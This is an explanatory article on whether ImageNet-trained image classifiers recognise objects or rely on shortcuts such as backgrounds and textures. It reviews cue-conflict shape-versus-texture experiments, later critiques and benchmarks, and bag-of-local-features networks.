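# What adversarial and out-of-distribution tests show about whether image classifiers have learned objects

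## Image classifiers and the tests that alter their inputs

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ox" or "teapot". Today's classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and the good ones label new photographs of the same sort very accurately. A network could do this by learning what the objects look like, or by learning the backgrounds and surface textures that usually appear with them. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to find out which it is by altering images and recording what happens to the label.

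### How training works

Image classifiers are usually trained on the part of ImageNet used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers assembled it. They sent the category names to image search engines, in English and several other languages, and then paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph contained the named object. From 2012 the competition had 1,000 categories (120 of them dog breeds), with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The labels are good, since the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five mistakes. They also encouraged workers to keep photographs with clutter or half-hidden objects, for variety. But they had no control over where people take pictures, and most pictures of oxen,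 for example, are taken on farms.

The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes pixel values as input and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per category. For each training photograph, the software computes a penalty called the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a single photograph equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch of photographs, making many passes through the collection.

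That formula contains no term for the object, so the network can use anything in the picture that helps to raise *p*. A *cue* is a property of the image from which one can guess the label, such as outline, surface pattern, colour or background. (The word "feature" is often used in the same sense, but it also refers to what a network has learned, so Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, keep the two words apart.) The loss does not distinguish cues that belong to the object from cues that merely accompany it.

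In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the label. In their simplified loss, usefulness is the only property of a feature that counts, so a detector for tails is treated the same as an equally useful detector for a faint pixel pattern that no human would notice.

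Conversely, training may fail to teach a network cues that do belong to the object. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that cross-entropy gives a network no incentive to account for everything in the image that bears on the class. If grass alone already brings *p* to 0.99 on most pictures of cows, the remaining loss on those pictures is about 0.01, so learning about horns can reduce it very little.

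### What held-out accuracy measures

After training, researchers measure accuracy on held-out photographs, which were not used to adjust the weights. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these photographs for which the most probable label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five most probable. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets about 76% top-1 and 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

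This measurement excludes the possibility that the network has memorised its training pictures, but it can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on pictures of this kind. The held-out images come from the same search engines by the same procedure, so whatever accompanies oxen in the training set also accompanies them in the test set. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

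Benchmark makers deliberately match the training and test sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. Shuffling makes the benchmark tidy, but it discards information about which regularities hold from one writer to the next, which would help show whether a cue is reliable.

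### A cow in a pasture

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a thought experiment, now the standard illustration, in which someone trains a network to separate cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network might learn the animals' shape or hide, or it might label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" without learning anything about either animal.

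Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A classifier that uses only the landscape scores 95%, while one that uses the animal's shape scores 100%. But nobody can tell from a score of 95% alone whether the errors come from relying on the landscape, from blur, or from small and distant animals. A classifier that relies on the landscape in easy cases and on the hide when the landscape is unclear could score nearly anything up to 100%. Testing more ordinary photographs can't show whether a classifier uses shape or hide, because every cow in them has both a cow's shape and a cow's hide.

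Telling the rules apart requires pictures in which the cues disagree. Only the landscape rule misclassifies a cow on a beach or a horse in a pasture. Separating the shape rule from the hide rule requires a stranger picture, such as a cow-shaped animal with an elephant's skin.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports what a commercial labelling service returned for three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. A third picture, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". These examples are weak evidence, because the authors chose them to illustrate a point and "cow" may have been the sixth label. The measured effect is real, however, and *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still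 finds gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points between typical and atypical surroundings in recent models.

*Context is All You Need (2026)* describes a more recent experiment on an ImageNet classifier that mislabels a photograph of a cow on a beach. The experimenters separately averaged the network's internal activations over pictures of farms, beaches and cities, then added or subtracted these averages while the network processed the cow photograph. Adding the farm average corrected the label, and also subtracting the beach average made the correction work over a wider range of strengths. Adding the city average and subtracting the beach average did not work. These results could mean that the network had registered the cow all along and that the beach interfered with its classification. But the farm average could also favour the label "ox" by itself, with or without a cow in the picture, and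 the failure with the city average fits that explanation fairly well.

In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task in which the algorithm also had to draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the purpose was to evaluate whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object itself rather than its context. A correct box is evidence that the model can find a cow, but the model may still have relied partly on the surrounding grass to label it.

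### Shortcuts

A rule like "green landscape, therefore cow" is a *shortcut*. The term in this sense comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on i.i.d. test images but fails when the test images differ systematically from the training images. A rule that fits the training images but fails even on i.i.d. test images is overfitted.

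In their toy example, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted them by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the experimenters moved the stars and moons to other corners, which showed that it had been using position. A convolutional network, which reuses the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

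Geirhos and colleagues also describe a case with higher stakes, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there.

An *out-of-distribution test* evaluates a classifier on images drawn differently from its training images. Geirhos and colleagues say a good one should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for most current models. The last requirement makes sense if the aim is to direct effort at unsolved problems. But it also means that the best-known tests were chosen partly because models fail them, so a long list of failures may not be a fair sample of how models perform.

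### Two ways to be wrong

Editing a picture may change what it shows, so researchers need to define the right answer for edited images carefully. The *reference label* is the label that people would agree on for an image, altered or not. Some papers call the source of this label the oracle. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) treat the oracle as a function that returns a class for each image, or a special "garbage" value if nobody could label it. In their experiments, they used a group of human labellers in place of this function and accepted a new label if at least about 70% of them agreed on it.

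An *adversarial example*, in the broadest sense, is an input that someone has deliberately constructed so that the classifier's answer differs from the reference label. A holiday snapshot of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution for most classifiers, but it isn't adversarial, because nobody made it to fool one.

When a tester alters an image that the model labels correctly, the edit either keeps the object and its reference label or changes the object into something with a different reference label. In either case, the model's answer can stay the same or change.

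| | The model's answer stays | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Object kept** | Correct | **Error:** the model is too sensitive. Tests for this replace the background or surface, or change pixels slightly, and leave the object recognisable. |
| **Object changed** | **Error:** the model is not sensitive enough. Tests for this alter the object and leave other cues in place. | Correct, provided that the new answer matches the new reference label |

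Tests that keep the object and tests that replace it are both necessary. A classifier that answers "cow" to every image would pass any test that keeps the cow, however unusual the background, but would fail a test that replaces the cow with a horse.

The two errors are more closely related than the table suggests. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, if an edit can be any size, the same image can be an example of either error, depending on which original it is compared with. Suppose a classifier answers "camel" for a cow on sand. If the original showed a cow in a pasture, the edit kept the animal but changed the answer from "cow" to "camel", so the classifier was too sensitive. If the original showed a camel on sand, the edit replaced the camel with a cow but the answer stayed "camel", so the classifier was not sensitive enough.

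Some tests don't fit the table. If an edit removes the cow and leaves an empty pasture, a classifier with no label for pastures cannot answer correctly. An image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, like those in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 texture experiments, tests whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture.

### The models under test

Researchers have run such tests on three main families of model.

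A *convolutional network*, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs, and deeper layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas. On the traditional account, the early layers detect edges, later ones detect parts such as wheels, and the last ones combine the parts into a whole object such as a car.

A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information among all the patches through an operation called attention. In a common design, one extra list of numbers collects information from the patches, and the final label depends on that list. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) examines this design.

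A *vision-language model* writes answers to questions about an image. It typically joins an image network to a language model, and its training data includes huge numbers of images from the web with accompanying text. Many papers also use the name for CLIP and similar models, which produce no text but score how well a given caption fits an image. CLIP classifies a photograph as a cow if "a photo of a cow" scores higher than the alternative captions.

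### Three claims

Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from a model's failure on one of these tests. For example, a classifier might correctly label a cow in a pasture but mislabel a cow on a beach.

The mildest conclusion is that the model does not use the animal and bases its answer on the grass. Even this goes slightly beyond the result, since the animal might contribute to the answer but have less influence than the sand. Supporting the claim would require varying the animal and the landscape separately and measuring how much each changes the answer.

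A wrong label can't establish the stronger claim that the model has not learned the object, meaning that nothing inside it distinguishes cows from other animals. Testing that claim requires looking inside the network. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks (2026)* notes that the internal representation and the final step that turns it into a label can play separable roles. In some of the wrong answers that Bersch and colleagues studied, many individual patches still carried evidence for the right object.

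The strongest claim is that the model does not understand the object. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what it means to understand a cow, and then show evidence that the model lacks that understanding. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

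## Texture against shape

The best-known picture that sets shape against texture is the cat with elephant skin that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71% and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81%. Its top three labels for the combined picture were "Indian elephant" (64%), "indri", a lemur (26%), and "black swan" (10%), which left almost no probability for any cat.

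Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. On the traditional account of convolutional networks, which holds that they recognise objects by shape, the answer should have been "cat". The networks usually chose the texture instead, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that they rely mainly on texture. Later experiments, mostly from 2022 onwards, have undermined much of that conclusion, but not all of it.

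### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues define *shape* as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including lines inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a cat's ear where it overlaps the head. They define *texture* as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Elephant skin fits this definition, but a bottle has no surface pattern that would identify it. For objects such as bottles and clocks, they used photographs of many of them side by side, reasoning that many bottles together form a kind of pattern.

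They began with simpler tests. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and oven, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) labelled correctly. Turning the objects grey did not affect the accuracy of people or networks. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was larger still for line drawings of the edges. The networks may need texture, or networks trained on photographs may do badly on anything that doesn't look like a photograph.

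To get around this, they made *cue-conflict images* with a technique called style transfer. The software runs an object photograph and a texture photograph through a trained network. It records where the network's pattern detectors respond in the object photograph, and which detectors tend to respond together in the texture photograph, regardless of where. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until the network's responses match both records. The result has the layout of the cat, covered in the elephant's texture.

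Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. Their analysis left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

The study included 97 human observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, with ten people in the main one. Each trial showed a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise cuts short further processing in the viewer's brain, which makes the comparison with a network's single pass fairer. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The main text gives the image's duration as 300 milliseconds and the appendix as 200, but only the shorter figure fits the stated total of 2.2 seconds per trial. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

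The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape category or the texture category:

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks' answers matched the texture more often than the shape.

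The experimenters told ten other people to ignore the textures, and they answered almost exactly like the people with neutral instructions. Ten more were told to ignore the shapes but still often clicked on the shape. Deeper, wider and smaller networks also favoured texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

The score changed less than one might expect in later networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, ran the same images through about twenty networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a much deeper version of ResNet-50, scored 29%, and CMT-B, which combines convolution with attention, scored 30%. InceptionV3 was the exception at 50%. They also tested three CLIP-type models trained on two billion captioned web images, and only one had a statistically significant preference for shape. Researchers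 still use the images, and Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) include them among their tests of texture bias in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*.

### Retraining on stylised photographs

A bias toward texture could come from the design of convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small area, or from the training photographs. Local patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet, since even a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70% top-5 accuracy.

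Geirhos and colleagues tested this by making texture uninformative. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur kept its outline, but its fur might now consist of brushstrokes unrelated to lemurs. Even after training on these images, the patch network's top-5 accuracy dropped to 10%, while a normal ResNet-50 reached 79%. The patch network's low score confirms that most of the local information had gone.

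This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The experimenters used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network could not simply have adapted to one method's output. The architecture had not changed, so a convolutional network need not rely more on texture than on shape.

They also emphasise that the retrained network worked well on ordinary photographs, with 82.6% top-5 accuracy and no further training. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network started from ImageNet weights and so had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on them fell from 76% to 60%.

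### Objections to the images

The most damaging objection is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture. When a cat is given elephant skin, the skin covers the background as well as the cat. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) painted the background of the original images white. The shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, with no change to the network. The share of images that counted towards the score stayed at about 66%, so the rise doesn't come from dropping difficult cases. With a landscape behind the object instead, the shape bias was 55%.

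They then shrank the masked objects to half size and got 88%. Their explanation is geometrical: halving an object's size halves the length of its contours but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. (The count of usable answers fell to 57% here, so this figure is a little less secure.)

In a second experiment, Wolff and Wolff trained small networks from scratch on artificial images, each containing two features from a set of three shapes, three textures and four coloured discs. They then showed the networks new pairings, in which the two features pointed to different classes. The networks tended to choose the class of whichever feature covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences. Features that varied more from image to image, or that appeared in only some pictures of their class, had less influence. When pixel counts were equal,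 they found no preference for colour, shape or texture. The artificial images were very different from pictures of cats, but the result fits what happened when they masked the cats.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, approached the background problem through child psychology. Psychologists show a child an unfamiliar object, give it a made-up name, and ask which of two other objects has the same name, one matching in shape and the other in texture. In these studies, the texture covers only the object, not the background. To test networks, Tartaglini and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that a network produces for the images just before its final labelling step. They counted a shape decision if the list for the first image was closer to that of the shape match than to that of the texture match, a procedure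 that excludes no trials.

With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 made shape decisions in only 2% of trials. With white backgrounds it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and vision transformers made shape decisions in 70 to 80% of trials. But a ResNet-50 with random weights also chose shape more often than texture. This might be because the shape match covered the same pixels as the first image, but the models still chose shape more often than chance when the experimenters moved the objects to random positions. An untrained network can't be using knowledge of objects, so a preference for shape on this test doesn't by itself show that a network has such knowledge. In a last experiment with unfamiliar shapes and textures, trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones, though all the networks did so less often than with familiar objects.

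White backgrounds are not necessarily the correct choice. Masking removes texture, but it also gives the object a crisp outline that it lacked before, and no mix of the two cues is neutral. ResNet-50's measured shape bias of 22% therefore depends on the images at least as much as on the network. But people who saw the same texture-filled pictures answered with the shape 96% of the time, so the choice of images doesn't explain why people and networks differ on them.

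Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that people's preference for shape may come partly from the icons they clicked to answer, which were silhouettes of the 16 objects. Someone unsure what to call a cat covered in clock faces might have looked for an icon that resembled something in the picture, and only the cat's outline would match. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies measured the effect. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own experiment, but they also used different images.

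There is better evidence that people couldn't identify many of the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people often can't identify the texture, they are unlikely to choose it, so the human score of 96% partly reflects how easy each cue is to recognize.

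Another problem is that the texture images contain shapes. A texture made of many clocks is full of round dials and hands, so a network that labels it "clock" may be responding to the contours of a single clock. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this when they defined texture. Kim and colleagues compared networks' results, class by class, on the conflict images and on plain silhouettes and line drawings. Success with the shape category correlated with success on line drawings, but hardly with success on silhouettes. Success with the texture category also correlated somewhat with success on the shape tests, which should not happen if the texture images contained no shape information. Some responses counted as texture may therefore be based on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts.

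The last objection concerns the scoring. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test counts only the 16 categories. If the network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks, when free to use any label, named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The restricted scoring therefore doesn't show how often the networks recognised neither cue. But it can't have produced the apparent preference for texture, because it raised the figure for shape more. ResNet-50's shape bias is slightly lower when all 1,000 labels are allowed.

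### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. *Preference* is which cue determines the model's answer when two cues conflict. *Reliance* is how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. *Cue sensitivity* is how well a model recognises a class from one cue, measured without comparison to another cue.

A classifier's preference for a cue, its reliance on that cue and its sensitivity to it can differ. For example, a classifier might recognise zebras perfectly from either their stripes or their outline alone, but follow the stripes when the two conflict. In a cue-conflict test, it would show a total preference for texture. Yet it would still recognise every zebra if they were all painted plain brown, so its reliance on texture is zero. Its sensitivity to both cues is as high as it can be.

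The shape bias measures preference only, and as a ratio it leaves out how often the model recognised anything. Kim and colleagues give the example of two models. On 100 images, the first names the shape in 8 and the texture in 2, and names neither in the other 90. The second names the shape in 80 and the texture in 20. Their scores are

8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

Both models have a shape bias of 80%, even though the first is nearly useless on these images and the second always identifies either the shape or the texture. The score can also rise because a model got worse. If the second model's shape answers fell from 80 to 45 and its texture answers from 20 to 5, its shape bias would rise to 90%.

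Something like this happens in practice when engineers store a network's weights with fewer binary digits, which they often do to save memory and which makes its calculations less exact. Kim and colleagues reduced the weights of several ResNets from 32 digits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, as expected, but the shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On their own test images, described below, recognition of both shape and texture declined.

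### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance on each cue, Burgert and colleagues damaged one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths fur or bark while preserving strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. For local shape they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, whose smaller tiles also cut through an object's parts. They removed colour by turning the picture grey.

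Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and either chose from a list of written names or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives the accuracy of people and networks on these pictures as a share of their accuracy on the undamaged photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
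| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the tiles should barely affect a network that relies purely on texture, since each tile keeps its surface pattern. But ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. People could label most of the same pictures, so the information was still there. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a reliance on texture in the original experiment.

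The comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair because the two edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the amount of fine detail in the image and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original, with 1 meaning no loss. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the bilateral filter, which left texture at 0.52, and 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, which left shape at 0.18.

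A rough correction is to divide the accuracy lost by the amount of the cue removed, which gives 0.43 for texture (0.205 / 0.479) and 0.88 for shape (0.724 / 0.824). The loss for shape is then about twice the loss for texture, instead of three and a half times. This calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the amount removed and that a unit of fine detail is comparable to a unit of edge similarity, and neither assumption is well supported.

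The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, and these easy photographs probably contain more cues than a network needs. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a network kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the shuffle. The filter removed half the texture, so the 38% loss of accuracy shows that networks rely substantially on texture. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

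Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges between tiles. The measure of fine detail can't reflect these edges because Burgert and colleagues cap it at 1. They acknowledge that some modern training methods cut up or mask images in similar ways, so the modern ResNet-50 may score better partly because it was trained on such images.

Their title goes further than their evidence. They show that ResNet-50 does not depend on texture alone and relies heavily on local contours. They did not measure what happens when shape and texture conflict, so a network could rely mostly on local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant.

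The features a classifier relies on also vary with its task. Burgert and colleagues ran the same edits on networks trained for medical and satellite images. Removing colour harmed many of the medical classifiers more than the other edits did. The satellite classifiers depended more on texture than the others did, which makes sense because a wheat field has no characteristic outline.

### Separate images for shape and texture

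Kim and colleagues instead tested each cue alone, with a set of 6,000 images called REFINED-BIAS. For shape they chose ten classes with a distinctive form, such as hourglass and clock. They isolated the object in each photograph, blurred its surface, and drew its contours in white on black. For texture they chose ten classes with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and cheetah. They cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them into a new image.

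They score a network by where the correct label comes in its ranking of all the labels. A correct label in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, and in hundredth place 1/100. Averaging over the *N* images for one cue gives the network's sensitivity to that cue:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) · Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference score comparable in form to the old shape bias.

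People and networks both find these images much easier to recognise than the cue-conflict images.

| | REFINED-BIAS, shape | REFINED-BIAS, texture | Cue-conflict, shape | Cue-conflict, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy of people | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Average accuracy of convolutional networks, all labels allowed | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

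The human results come from separate groups that did slightly different tasks, since people had to name two things in each cue-conflict image. These differences may explain some of the gap, but probably not a drop from 87% to 42%.

ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The sensitivities that Kim and colleagues list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 instead of 0.49. By either figure, ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture about equally well.

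Results on the two sets of images differ most for *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on images with small pixel changes chosen to make it fail. On the cue-conflict images, this training greatly increases the shape bias, from 22% for the standard network to 74% for the ResNet-50 trained against the largest changes. On the new images, the same ResNet-50 was less sensitive than the standard network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Across all twelve adversarially trained networks, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference.

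Adversarial training doesn't seem to make a network better at recognising contours, but these results don't prove that the old score was wrong. The two tests measure different things, so a network might be worse with each cue separately and still classify by shape when an image shows a cat with elephant skin.

#### Checking a test against expectations

Kim and colleagues nevertheless treat the old result as an error because of how they validated their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. They sorted 31 ResNet-50s into five groups by training method, expecting four of the methods to raise the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five expectations, while the cue-conflict results matched one.

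This reasoning is partly circular, because a benchmark trusted for agreeing with the expectations can't also be evidence that they were right. How much this matters depends on the expectation. Training on images in which only the shape predicts the label should increase the use of shape, and a test that doesn't detect the increase is flawed. The prediction about adversarial training is much less certain. Such training discourages a network from using fine pixel patterns, and textures consist largely of fine patterns, so it would have been just as reasonable to expect a shift towards shape.

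The agreement also depends on which classes are tested. When Kim and colleagues repeated the check with classes that have a less distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training had a significant effect but none of the four shape-promoting methods did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. A sceptic would say that the benchmark confirms the expectations only for some classes.

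A better check uses networks whose design limits what they can recognise. The network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot recognise an overall outline, and on REFINED-BIAS its sensitivity is 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, shape sensitivity rises to 0.24. This pattern is what we would expect from the patch sizes alone. However, these networks also score as more than 90% texture-biased on the cue-conflict images, so the check supports the new images but isn't evidence against the old ones.

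#### Hourglasses and strawberries

Because the test uses different classes for shape and texture, its preference score compares how well a network recognises, say, an hourglass from its contours with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. No image contains both cues, so the test can't show which one the network would rely on if both were present. If the ten texture classes happen to be harder than the ten shape classes, the score shifts towards shape for reasons unrelated to the network.

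If human accuracy replaces reciprocal ranks in the formula, people get a shape preference of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.87), or 0.53, close to ResNet-50's 0.50. Yet people recognise nearly all of the contour drawings, while convolutional networks recognise fewer than half. People chose from a much shorter list, which partly explains the gap. The separate sensitivities are more informative than the ratio, as they are for the models with 8% and 80%.

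The choice of classes also limits what the sensitivities can show. An hourglass has little texture, so a network has to learn its shape to label it. Cats have both a distinctive outline and distinctive fur, so a network that learned the contours of hourglasses may still have learned only the fur of cats. Testing this would require contour drawings and surface patches of the *same* classes.

### Whether a stronger shape bias helps

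The title of the 2018 paper also claims that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Geirhos and colleagues based this claim on four versions of ResNet-50. The table combines their results with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues later measured for the two networks trained on both kinds of image. Corruption error summarises how badly a network does on photographs damaged by noise, blur, fog and similar effects, so lower is better.

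| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias is the least accurate, and on this benchmark it is no more robust than the standard network, though it did much better in separate tests with noise and altered contrast. The most accurate network, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, has almost the same shape bias as the standard network, so its advantage can't come from a stronger preference for shape. It might still come from recognising shapes better, since its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS is 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the standard network. Training on repainted photographs may also help just by adding variety. Burgert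 and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylised images improved robustness independently of shape bias.

Comparisons across many networks conflict on whether more accurate networks have a higher shape bias. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower shape bias on the cue-conflict images, which agrees with a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper. Among networks of different design with similar training, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Burgert and colleagues take Gavrikov and Keuper's results to mean that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

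The sensitivities give more consistent results. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture, as one would expect if both cues are useful. But a better training method probably improves most kinds of recognition at once, so the correlation doesn't show that learning more about shape made these networks more accurate.

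## Object parts and their arrangement

A network that recognises an object by its shape may be using local shape, such as the arc of a bicycle tyre or the hook of a handlebar. Or it may be using *configuration*, the arrangement of the parts, such as two wheels in line with a frame joining them and a saddle on top. Configuration doesn't depend on what the parts are. As Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, small green dots can form a square, and so can any other marks in the same arrangement.

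A silhouette shows both how an object's parts fit together and the outlines of individual parts, so a network might recognise a bicycle's silhouette from the arcs of its tyres alone.

Suppose someone takes a bicycle apart, spreads the pieces over the floor and photographs them. Every part is in the picture, with its usual contours and surface. A person would see at once that nobody could ride the bicycle, but would probably still choose "bicycle" if they had to pick one label from a list. A classifier that uses only the parts gives the same label, just as confidently as it would for an assembled bicycle.

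### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks whose output cannot depend on how the parts of an image are arranged. They named these networks BagNets after bag-of-words, an old method of sorting documents that counts the words in each one and ignores their order. The network in the previous section that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels is a BagNet.

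A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the filters that combine neighbouring positions with filters that cover one position at a time, so that no response depends on a region more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network turns each patch of that size into a list of 2,048 numbers, and from this list it calculates how strongly the patch supports each of the 1,000 labels. It then averages over the patches:

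*s*(label) = (1/*P*) · Σ *e*(label, patch)

Here *e* is the support that one patch gives to the label, and *P* is the number of patches. A final step converts the 1,000 averages into probabilities.

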